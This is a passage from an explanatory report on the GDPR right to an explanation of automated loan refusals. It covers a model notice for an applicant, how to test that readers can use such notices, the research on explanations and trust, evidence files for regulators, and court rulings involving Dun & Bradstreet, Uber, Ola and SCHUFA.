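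These figures show that the name raised the chance of refusal from 48% to 65%, but not whether this application would otherwise have been approved. The increase is still enough to make a notice that cites only the missed payment misleading. Adding the applicant's ethnic origin to the list of reasons would not make the decision lawful. The lender has to decide again using a procedure that does not use ethnic origin. If that procedure is the same model with the direction neutralised, the engineer has to repeat the tests on the altered model, since that is the model the lender now applies.

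## Writing the notice and testing whether people can use it

Once reruns and interventions have confirmed the engineer's statements, someone at the lender has to turn them into a letter. Criteria 5 and 6 require the letter to be concise and intelligible, and usable for contesting the decision. Both depend on what people can do after reading it, so the lender has to test the letter on readers as well as against the model.

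### A notice for the applicant with 32 points

In this example, the missed payment was a phone bill from September 2025, and the lender refused the loan on 1 December 2026. The left-hand column is the whole notice.

| Text of the notice | What it is for |
|---|---|
| We refused your loan application on 1 December 2026 using an automated system, with no employee involved. You scored 32 points and needed 50. | Criterion 1 (the procedure actually applied), including the cut-off |
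| We used your income (€1,800 a month), your time at your address (8 months) and a credit bureau record of a phone bill missed in September 2025. | Criterion 2 (which data), and criterion 6, because the applicant can check each item and knows where the record came from |
| Every €100 of monthly income adds a point. We deduct points for a payment missed in the last 24 months and for under 12 months at an address, plus extra if you have both. | Criterion 1, on how the system uses the data |
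| Your deductions came to 26 points. | Criterion 3 (why this result) |
| Without the missed payment, you would have scored 54 and we would have approved the loan. Twelve months at your address would have raised your score only to 48, but an income of at least €2,000 as well would have been enough. | Criterion 4 (what would have changed the result), and criterion 6 |
| Our system may change before you next apply. | Keeps the previous sentences from sounding like a promise |
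| If anything here is wrong or missing, write to us. An employee who can change the decision will review it. | Criterion 6, and the safeguards in Article 22(3) |

Criterion 5 applies to the whole text. Criterion 7 (checkable) mainly concerns the evidence file, which has an entry for each of these figures.

The notice mentions "a credit bureau record" because that wording stays true even if the bureau made a mistake, whereas "you missed a phone bill" might not. It gives the month and the type of bill because someone with a dozen accounts could not check a notice that said only "one missed payment". The Shapley values and the statement about an income of €3,600 stay in the evidence file. The lender must also explain the consequences of the decision. Here the only consequence is the refusal, but a lender that bars new applications for six months would have to mention that too.

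### Two drafts that fail

An engineer might prefer to send the calculation:

"Score = 40 + 1800/100 − 10(1) − 4(1) − 12(1) = 32. Minimum: 50."

This draft is accurate and much shorter than the notice, but the applicant cannot tell that the first 1 in brackets stands for a phone bill, so they have nothing to check against their own records. The draft fails criteria 2 and 6. It also fails criterion 5, because the Court of Justice held that a complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation. A key to the symbols would help, but the applicant would still have to work out that correcting one fact removes two of the deductions.

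A customer service department might send this instead:

"We considered several factors, including your financial history and personal circumstances. Unfortunately, your application did not meet our lending criteria."

The lender could send these sentences to everyone it refuses, so they do not explain this result (criterion 3). They also do not identify the data (criterion 2) or give the applicant anything specific to dispute (criterion 6). But they are polite and easy to read, so this draft might well score higher than the good notice if the lender asked people only whether a letter was clear and pleasant.

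### Measuring what readers can do

In a better trial, the lender recruits people without technical training, asks each to play an applicant based on a short description, and randomly assigns them to read either the notice or one of the failing drafts.

Participants can start by predicting the results of changed applications. For example, would the applicant have got the loan with 12 months at the address and an income of €1,900? According to the notice, 12 months gives 48 points and each extra €100 of income adds one, so the score is 49 and the answer is no. Without the missed payment, but with the recent move and an income of €1,500, the score is 51 and the answer is yes. With eight such questions, someone who guesses has only a 3.5% chance (9/256) of getting seven or more right.

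The trial also needs to test whether readers can spot an error in the notice. Half the readers get a description saying they paid the September phone bill on time, which contradicts the notice. The other half get a description that agrees with the notice, to show how many people would dispute any letter. The lender counts how many readers in each half report a mistake, and asks those readers what would happen if the lender corrected it.

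Finally, readers write an objection. Markers who do not know which letter each reader saw check whether the reader identified a fact and explained what is wrong with it or what is missing. "I paid that bill on 3 September, and here is my bank statement" counts, unlike "This is unfair".

The lender should set the pass marks before the trial and recruit enough people. Suppose it requires that at least 75% of all readers would find the planted error. If 34 out of 40 people in the trial find it, the true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 93%, so the trial is too small to tell whether the notice passes. If 170 out of 200 find it, which is also 85%, the range narrows to 79% to 89%, and the notice passes.

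Predicting another person's score is harder than anything the criteria strictly require. Someone can say why the lender refused, and name a fact to dispute, without being able to do it. Poor predictions are therefore a reason to look for a misleading sentence rather than an automatic failure. The GDPR does not require any of these trials, and a lender could not run one for every letter, but the lender can test the template its letters come from on a range of cases that includes unusual combinations.

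### The wrongly recorded payment

If the credit bureau did confuse the applicant with a namesake, correcting the record removes both the deduction for the missed payment and the extra one for the combination. The score rises to 40 + 18 − 4 = 54, and the refusal becomes an approval. The applicant can see from the notice that the record is wrong and that the error caused the refusal. If the address were wrong instead, the notice would show that correcting it gives a score of only 48.

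Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, count this as one of the strongest grounds for challenging a decision. They prove that if a model gives the results that people's data justify, and a person can show that their true data would have given a different result, then the decision is wrong by the lender's own standards. The lender could reject that conclusion only by doubting the model it relies on.

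Huang and Grote (2026) conclude in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data. "Without the missed payment, you would have scored 54" reads the same whether the record is right or wrong. The applicant finds the error in the sentence that lists the data, and the counterfactual then shows that it is worth pursuing. If a lender sent only one of the two, some applicants would miss the mistake or not realise that it mattered.

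Huang and Grote also distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. The notice and a bank statement should be enough to trigger a review. Before the decision can be overturned, the lender has to establish that the bureau's record is wrong and rerun the model. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) similarly leaves open whether an explanation that helps someone decide to contest is enough for the review itself.

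When a model uses many inputs, no notice can cover every possible correction. Huang and Grote, like Freiesleben and colleagues, therefore suggest letting people test a limited number of changes on the model. An applicant who found two errors could enter both corrections and see the result, without depending on the lender's choice of examples.

### Trust, ratings and understanding

Researchers often skip the kind of trial described above. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods tested them on people. Studies that do test on people may only ask for their opinions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, 167 participants rated counterfactuals on questions such as whether the explanation was satisfying.

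People's opinions of an explanation are easy to improve. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to explanation charts raised people's trust and their own ratings of how well they understood. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants who could experiment with counterfactuals reported much higher trust and understanding than those who saw static explanations. Users also often equated "understandable" decisions with "fair" ones. An applicant who makes that mistake may accept a refusal they should contest.

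Röber and colleagues tested understanding more directly. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. Each of four groups received either no explanation, feature importance scores (a form of attribution), ordinary counterfactuals, or counterfactuals that gave a range of values instead of a single one. While people could see the AI's prediction, only the group with ranges estimated the true price significantly better than the group with no explanation.

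The participants then had to predict what the AI would say about new houses, and no group did significantly better than another. But when people could choose between their own estimate and the AI's, those who had seen ranges chose the AI's significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation. Röber and colleagues also treat the better price estimates as a sign of understanding, which is reasonable for someone taking advice. For a refused applicant, the prediction task seems closer to what matters. The notice still uses "at least €2,000" because a range is more informative and adds only two words.

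*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared attributions and counterfactuals in lending. In the study, 288 people decided whether to approve eight loan requests with no AI, with only an AI's recommendation, or with a recommendation and one of four kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals made their decisions more accurate, which attributions did not, but participants found counterfactuals less understandable. A lender that chose between the two by asking people which was clearer could therefore pick the less useful one.

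Explanations can also make people accept mistakes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with over 1,500 participants, who were more likely to accept an AI's decisions, including wrong ones, when it explained them. Their final answers were no more accurate. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants broadly welcomed explanations, but the explanations did not change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. The study suggests a placebo effect, in which the presence of a justification raises trust whatever it contains.

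Most of these participants were using an AI's advice to complete a task, and none had lost a loan they wanted. A real applicant has more reason to read carefully and be suspicious. These studies cannot be used to predict how many applicants would find a wrong record, but they do show that a lender should test this rather than rely on ratings.

### What legal experts made of the standard outputs

Lawyers have a different view of what an explanation is for. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) approached about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions, and obtained nine usable questionnaires and six interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's internal legal adviser and judged explanations of loan refusals made by a model trained on German credit data.

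Each expert saw a chart of average SHAP values for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision. The three were a SHAP chart for that applicant, a table of counterfactuals from the tool DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from the tool LORE, with one rule for the refusal and one for the opposite result.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Understanding the decision | Contesting it |
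|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | Unclear, with nothing about the individual | Not adequate |
| SHAP, one decision | 8 | Helpful to varying degrees, though the charts were confusing | Evenly divided |
| DiCE counterfactuals | 6 | Helpful, but questions remained | Adequate, by a small majority |
| LORE rules | 4 | From "not at all" to "very well" | Not adequate, or undecided |

One expert valued the counterfactuals because customers could check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought they were "great to make a customer happy", but could not see how they would help anyone assess discrimination. One expert said of the SHAP charts that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". That is legally true, since Article 22(3) does not require a good reason, but a customer who does not understand the explanation is unlikely to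 succeed.

Interviews with nine experts cannot settle which method is best, and the experts were guessing at what an average customer would understand. State and colleagues make no claim to general validity. The experts also saw the tools' output with only a short description, not a finished letter. Their requests are more useful than their scores. They wanted plain language, an account of the individual case, and often a combination of general and individual information, all of which the notice provides. One interviewee suggested layers, with a short answer first and more detail for those who ask. Two interviewees also argued strongly for a justification of the decision, which the notice does not contain.

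### Whether causes are enough for a challenge

Wachter and colleagues think that people can contest a decision without being given a justification for it. In their example, someone who learns that a low income led to a refusal can object that the figure is wrong without knowing why the system treats income as relevant. The wrongly recorded phone bill fits this argument.

Górski argues that applicants need more than a list of causes to challenge a decision. They have the right to put their case, but to do so they need arguments to answer, and a list of causes contains none. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot justify a ruling merely by noting that the expert reached a conclusion.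 In Górski's view, a bank should likewise not be able to justify a decision merely by noting the result its scoring system produced.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a loan partly because of the applicant's career breaks, which were for parental leave. An attribution shows that "breaks" counted against the applicant, but not the rule behind this. An applicant who can see the rule can make the stronger objection that the model is biased against people who take parental leave.

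The disagreement becomes smaller once one separates the objections an applicant might make.

| Objection | What the applicant needs to know | Is it in the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| "I paid that bill." | What the lender recorded, and whether it mattered | Yes |
| "You may not use my ethnic origin." | Whether it affected the result | Only if the lender tested for it and reports it |
| "I have €20,000 in savings." | Which facts the lender considered, and what it was trying to predict | The facts, but not the aim |
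| "Moving house doesn't make me a bad borrower." | Why the lender counts a recent move | No |

Knowing the causes of the decision is enough for the first objection. It is also enough for the second, because the law already supplies the standard for judging the lender. Huang and Grote argue that a person who would have been accepted if they had been white has grounds to demand that the decision be revoked, even if a smaller change would also have reversed it. That information is hard to get. A system might still refuse the person if they were only white or only male, yet accept them if they were both, so someone has to test combinations of traits. Three yes-or-no traits give 7 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

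The savings are what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, facts outside the model's inputs that would change the decision if someone considered them. The lender invites such evidence by asking in the notice for anything "missing", but could add that it was estimating whether the applicant would repay.

Only the last objection requires a justification. An applicant who knows that the move lowered their score can complain about it, but the lender can simply agree that it did. Freiesleben and colleagues make a related point about explanations that clash with common sense. If an applicant finds it odd that a move lowers the score more after a missed payment, that may reveal an error in the model, but it does not show that this decision was wrong.

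The lender could meet the objection with one more sentence: "We count these facts together because 15% of past customers with both did not repay, compared with 4% of other customers." An authority can check the percentages, and the applicant can answer that, unlike most of the people in the figures, they moved to start a permanent job. The sentence would accurately describe the lender's reasons only if someone had considered the figures when approving the model.

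The legal case for requiring such a sentence is weaker than the practical one. "The procedure and principles actually applied" most naturally means how the lender reached the result, although "principles" might also include reasons. State and colleagues point out that the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions recommend telling people why the controller considers each category of data relevant, but only as good practice. Górski relies more on the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment, including its logic and its risks. This right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human takes part in the decision. But the directive also uses the word "logic", and is no clearer than the GDPR about what it means.

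*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) proposes presenting explanations as arguments that other arguments can defeat. In the applicant's case, the bureau's record would be an argument for refusal, and proof of payment would defeat it. The applicant could also challenge the rule that links a recent move to default. This form suits a dispute well, but most learned models do not calculate by weighing arguments, so the lender would have to show that the arguments match what its model did. The paper includes testing in real judicial settings in its list of future work.

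### Explanations that placate

Metikoš, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), doubts that the right to an explanation helps people contest decisions at all. In the March 2025 blog post *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš called the Court's judgment "a pyrrhic victory for contestation". The Court required explanations that people can understand, but it excluded in-depth technical information and introduced a burdensome procedure for weighing trade secrets and other people's privacy against the rights of the person seeking an explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, a Dutch case note from April 2025, adds that a formula an ordinary person cannot read might still help a computer scientist who wants to criticise the system. It predicts that only the most persistent and patient people will get an answer.

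By August, Metikoš had a more serious complaint in *A Procedural Sedative*, that controllers, who write the explanations themselves and do not want to be held accountable, may use them to calm people down. This is plausible because research on procedural justice has found that people value being heard and seeing how a procedure works, even when this does not affect the outcome. A considerate letter could therefore satisfy someone who ought to complain. The studies in which explanations raised trust but not understanding also support this concern.

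However, the judgment does not prevent a lender from giving more than a plain summary, or an authority from examining the technical record. Metikoš also concedes in the case note that the right remains an important way to hold controllers to account, and that people can learn the main factors in their profile and how different facts would have changed the assessment. That information is enough for the applicant with the wrong phone bill to get the refusal reversed.

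The lender can also use the trial with the planted error to test whether its notice reassures people without helping them spot mistakes. Suppose that 20 out of 100 readers of the "several factors" letter would contest the refusal, whether or not the record is wrong. A more reassuring letter might reduce this to 5 in both groups, and readers would probably rate it highly. A useful notice might lead 80 to contest when the record is wrong and 15 when it is right. The difference between the groups matters most, because a notice that made everyone contest would be no better than the first two letters at helping people recognise a mistake.

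However, trials with readers cannot detect a notice that is clearly written but false. If the notice attributed a refusal to the phone bill when the model had based it on something else, readers could still use the notice to predict results, find the planted error and write a relevant objection. Metikoš's concern about accuracy therefore still applies even if the notice easily passes criteria 5 and 6.

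The applicant needs more than an accurate notice. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) identifies five kinds of barrier to contesting an automated decision, including not knowing the reason for it. People also need access to evidence, somewhere to bring their challenge, clear standards for judging it, and a remedy if they succeed. In the last line of the notice, the lender promises a review by an employee who can change the decision. If that employee merely confirms the score, the applicant will have to take the bank statement to someone outside the lender.

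## Submitting the evidence to an authority or court

Suppose the employee who reviews the refusal ignores the bank statement and confirms the score of 32. The applicant complains to the supervisory authority, which asks the lender to prove that its notice is true. Criterion 7 (checkable) now matters most. The lender may answer that its scoring is a trade secret.

### When the controller claims secrecy

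EU law protects information as a trade secret if people in the field do not generally know it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender's weights could well qualify. In Austria, where the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (D&B) case began, the Supreme Court treats profiling algorithms as trade secrets. The country's data protection act also generally denied people access that would compromise a business or trade secret.

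In paragraphs 67 to 76 of its 2025 judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU replaced that rule with a procedure. It started from the principle that data protection is not an absolute right and that access should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets and other people's personal data. But under recital 63 of the GDPR, protecting those rights cannot justify refusing to provide any information. In an earlier case, the Court had held that a national court may need to see protected personal data itself before it can weigh the interests involved. The national court may then disclose some or all of the data to the other side, as far as an effective remedy requires.

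The Court applied the same approach to explanations. A controller that thinks the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the "allegedly protected information" to the supervisory authority or court, which then balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. Because the authority or court must do this case by case, a member state cannot fix the result in advance, which rules out the Austrian exclusion.

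The example notice shows how a real conflict could arise, because a competitor can work out the whole model from this one letter. Its figures show that the applicant would have scored 58 without the 26 points of deductions. By comparing 58 with the other two scores, 54 and 48, the competitor can tell that a recent move takes off 4 points and a missed payment 10, so having both must take off another 12. The competitor also knows that each €100 of income adds a point, so the score must start at 40. A real model has far more parameters, so each letter would reveal much less, but a lender that sends thousands of letters might still worry.

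The lender could ask to leave out the points and instead write, "We would have approved the loan without the missed payment. Twelve months at your address would not have been enough on its own." An authority could reasonably agree, because the applicant can still contest the phone bill. But it should not let the lender leave out the bill, which is the applicant's own data and the fact they most need to know.

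#### Two ways to obtain the file

The procedure covers information that the controller has to provide to the person. A lender might argue that it has nothing to submit, because a formula alone is not an adequate explanation and so it never owed the applicant its formula. Advocate General Richard de la Tour partly anticipated this argument in his Opinion for the Court of Justice of the EU. He thought that plain-language explanations would seldom reveal a trade secret, but that the extra information needed to verify them sometimes would.

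Trade secrecy gives the lender little basis for refusing an authority, which can demand the file under Article 58(1)(e). Professional secrecy binds the authority's staff during and after their time in office, so the lender cannot easily object that its secrets would leak.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court must check that the controller's information is accurate. The answer in paragraph 76 deals only with how much the person may see. An authority could follow it and approve a redacted explanation without checking whether the explanation was true. D&B's duty to explain its actual profiling suggests that the authority should check, but the judgment does not set out how.

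### What the evidence file should contain

No court has prescribed what an evidence file must contain. The proposal below lists what an examiner would need in order to test each claim in the example notice.

| Item in the file | Claim in the notice | What the examiner can do |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy of the model, with its version and the dates it was in use | The score of 32 | Enter the logged inputs and see whether the result is 32 |
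| The inputs as the system used them, with the source and time of each | The income, the 8 months at the address and the bureau's record | Compare them with the application form and the bureau's reply |
| The cut-off and policy rules on the day of the decision | The 50 points needed | Look for a rule that would have refused the applicant whatever the score |
| The log of each step from application to refusal | That no employee was involved | Look for manual changes |
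| Reruns of the whole system on changed inputs | The scores of 54 and 48, and the income of €2,000 | Repeat them, then try changes the lender did not choose |
| The four combinations of M and A, and the test that switches off h | The extra deduction for having both | Switch off h and see whether the score rises to 44 |
| The reference person, method and settings, with the date the lender fixed them | The 26 points of deductions | Confirm that the comparison is with someone on the same income who scores 58 |
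| All faithfulness checks, including failed ones | That the notice mentions every fact that mattered | Look for an input that moves the score but is missing from the notice |
| Other applicants' cases, without their names | The description of how the system works | See whether the same model reproduces their scores |
| The record of past reviews | That an employee can change the decision | Count how many reviews changed a result |

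The last item would help this applicant most. If employees had reviewed 400 refusals and changed none, the authority would have good reason to doubt the promise at the end of the notice.

The lender needs the frozen copy because a dispute can continue long after the model has been replaced. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling against D&B and the Court of Justice's judgment. A lender that retrained its model every month would have replaced it more than 60 times in that period. The file also has to record random seeds and software versions, or a rerun may not give the original result.

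The weakness of a file compiled by the lender is that the lender decides what goes in. The copy of the model might not be the one that made the decision, and one person's score may not reveal this, as with the formula that the expert wanted from D&B. The examiner can test the copy against scores the lender has already sent to other people, which it can no longer alter. Only 2 in 100 applicants have the combination that would expose a copy without the hidden unit, but a random sample of 200 letters has only about a 2% chance of including none of them (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018).

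The examiner should be able to run the model on inputs they choose. Reading the lender's reruns is quicker, but those reruns cover only the claims the lender expected someone to test.

### Whether authorities can use it

CK's case is not encouraging, because the City of Vienna accepted an inadequate explanation and the Verwaltungsgericht Wien needed an outside expert to specify a better one.

Much of the proposed file takes less expertise than that to check. An official with a working copy of the model can change one input, rerun the model and read the new score without understanding how the model calculates it. Checking a SHAP reference sample takes some statistical training, and checking an attribution graph takes a specialist. A lender that supports its notice with reruns therefore makes the official's job easier and has less reason to fear that the official will misunderstand the file.

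Authorities may lack time more than skill. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, warned that growing numbers of complaints, driven partly by AI, were straining the authorities' resources, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, according to the same article. An authority can also issue orders or settle complaints, so a low rate of fines does not prove that it investigates badly. Still, a lender could reasonably guess that nobody will ever examine most of its files.

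#### What the applicant loses

According to Richard de la Tour's Opinion for the Court of Justice of the EU, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien feared that if the file were shown only to officials, people might be unable to check whether an explanation was accurate or to contest the decision.

How much this matters depends on the error. The applicant can identify the wrong phone bill from the notice alone, but the official would probably not notice it in the file, where M = 1 looks normal. If the lender had left an input out of the notice, the official could find it by running the model, while the applicant would have no reason to suspect it. The applicant also loses the chance to have their own expert ask questions the official did not think of.

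The EU's directive on trade secrets contains a possible compromise. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, a court can restrict documents to a small group that includes at least one individual from each side and their lawyers. The Vienna court raised this as a model. The Court of Justice of the EU did not adopt it for explanations but allowed partial disclosure, so a national court could perhaps let an applicant's expert examine the file in confidence. An authority could at least tell the applicant which statements it tested and with what result. This would reveal none of the lender's secrets, although the applicant would still have to trust the authority.

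### Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already faced the trade-secret defence in 2023. Drivers from London, supported by a union, had asked the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola how their algorithms treated them. On 4 April the court granted most of the requests in three rulings. Metikoš (2023) analysed the rulings that June in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*.

The first ruling concerned how Uber matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated average ratings. The court ordered Uber to disclose the factors it considered and their respective weight "on an aggregate level", wording from the regulators' 2018 guidelines. One driver's request failed. Since the 2025 judgment, aggregate weights would hardly be enough to explain a particular result.

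Ola had given its drivers some digital files and copies of documents, but refused their requests for information about its fraud probability score, their "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the Ola ruling, reports that the court found this refusal wrong. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision, or to challenge it. This requirement is closer to criteria 3 and 6 than the order about aggregate weights is.

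In the third case, Uber had blocked four drivers' accounts. According to WageIndicator, Uber told them they had broken its terms by committing fraud, and they lost a significant part of their income. Uber argued that people had been involved in the decisions. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that, for three of the four drivers, the court found Uber had not shown that this involvement was meaningful. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not established that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Uber had the burden of proof, so a lender that claims its loan officers really decide should expect to have to prove it too.

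Both companies said that an answer would expose their trade secrets. The court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information. The Court of Justice later largely agreed, but added a duty to show the disputed material to an authority or court.

The drivers won their case but did not immediately get an explanation. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The €584,000 is equivalent to 146 days at that daily rate.

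A separate complaint by 171 French drivers led to a much larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the authority's finding that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had automatically blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings and had not told them enough about these decisions. The French authority, the CNIL, worked with its Dutch counterpart on the checks and the analysis of the evidence, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It has appealed. The published summaries do not divide the fine between the two violations, so it is impossible to tell how large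 a fine for the poor information alone would have been.

In another Dutch appeal case, a user of the social network X asked for his personal data, including entries in an internal system called Guano Notes. X objected that full disclosure would reveal confidential business information. According to the law firm BarentsKrans, the court granted almost all of the request and let X withhold only employees' names and the exact times of their actions. The case concerned access to data rather than the explanation of a decision, but a court could review a lender's evidence file item by item in the same way.

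### Credit agencies after the 2025 judgment

The Court of Justice sent CK's case back to Vienna, where the Verwaltungsgericht had to decide what D&B must disclose and whether any of it could stay secret. It is unclear how that court has ruled since, so the best Austrian evidence of what followed is the September 2025 decision against the agency KSV1870. In that decision, the data protection authority found the agency's description of effects as "positive, negative or neutral" trivial. PPC Land reports that the authority also held the automated scoring itself unlawful under Article 22, a defect that a better explanation would not have cured.

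The administrative court in Wiesbaden, Germany, which had referred the SCHUFA case to the Court of Justice, ruled against the credit agency SCHUFA in late 2025. A lender had rejected a woman's loan application after SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA had not explained the factors and weighting that produced the score. The article dates the 137-page decision to 19 November, but a summary from the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland dates it to 19 December.

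According to that summary, the court held that abstract or general information was not enough. SCHUFA had to describe the procedure so that one could follow which personal data it had used and in what way ("auf welche Art"). The phrase "in what way" supports the broad reading of the 2025 judgment. The court ordered the data protection commissioner of Hesse to act against SCHUFA but left the choice of means to the commissioner. The woman won a better explanation in principle, but the court did not specify what it must contain.

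Two Bavarian courts had disagreed earlier that year. On 4 April the regional court Munich II rejected a claim for information about a score because, according to the headnotes of LG München II (2025), there was no automated decision under Article 22 and the credit agency could rely on its trade secret. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's judgment unless the regional court had seen the algorithm and weighed the interests. On 29 April the regional court in Bayreuth held that a credit agency must explain which inputs affect a score, in what way and with what weight, and that its trade secret is no obstacle, according to the headnotes of LG Bayreuth (2025). Taken as a general rule, that would also leave no room for weighing the interests.

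The Munich court also held that a controller has answered an access request once it gives information that it presents as complete. Suspecting that the answer is incomplete or inaccurate does not entitle the person to more. If other courts follow this, criterion 7 would be of little use in a private lawsuit, because someone who suspects a false explanation usually has only a suspicion. CK had unusually good grounds for hers, since her good score contradicted the refusal. Most people would do better to complain to an authority, which can demand the evidence without first proving that something is wrong. They could also refer a court to D&B's duty to explain its actual profiling.

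### Changing the score instead of explaining it

SCHUFA has also worked on its model. In slides for a German law conference in autumn 2025, Blasek (2025) counted more than 250 criteria in SCHUFA's six industry scores, over 100 of them partly hard to explain. Blasek concluded that the agency had to change course significantly. SCHUFA says its transparency campaign began in 2022, before the Court of Justice ruled on its scores. It first introduced a score simulator and an app, and planned a new "transparency model" for autumn 2025.

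Blasek still marked that model as work in progress, so the slides are evidence of a plan, not proof that SCHUFA replaced its scores. A short published table of points would be the kind of interpretable model that Rudin recommends, and consumers could use it to add up their own scores. A simulator that shows only how changes affect a score would be more like counterfactual explanations, and the old model would still produce the scores.

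Even a fully readable new score would not explain an old refusal. The woman in Wiesbaden asked about the 85.96% that SCHUFA had calculated with its earlier procedure, which is the one "actually applied" to her. A controller that changes its model can make its future notices easier to write, but it still needs the evidence for its past decisions.

### What the authorities and courts examined

Most of the controllers that lost had given people either very little information or statements too general to explain anything. An official could see this by reading the text, without examining the model. In D&B, the exception, the Vienna court suspected that the explanation was false, but no technical test prompted that suspicion.

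Controllers have had more success arguing that they owed no explanation. The agency in Munich won partly on that ground, and so, for now, did the agency whose case reached Austria's highest administrative court in June 2026. In 2020, the Austrian authority had required an explanation for a decision that was not fully automated, and Metikoš hoped in 2023 that this broader view would prevail. The 2026 ruling makes that less likely because it requires proof of a specific automated decision about the person. A lender that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has more to gain from disputing whether Article 22 applies than from defending a poor explanation.

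None of these decisions is reported to have assessed an interpretability method. The courts and authorities asked for factors, weights, reasons and individual detail, and left the controllers to find them. The expert in Vienna came closest to a technical test, but relied on a formula and comparison cases, which need no interpretability tool. So neither lenders nor applicants can cite these rulings as approving or rejecting SHAP or counterfactuals.

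According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the Dutch authority published a 31-page draft on the right to an explanation in April 2026. The draft covers the content, timing and presentation of explanations, the boundary between general and specific explanations, and the limits that trade secrets can place on disclosure. In its description of a workshop on the draft, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority warned that black-box systems pose serious risks to transparency and promised final guidance later in the year. Such guidance does not bind courts, but it could give examiners a common list of things to ask for.
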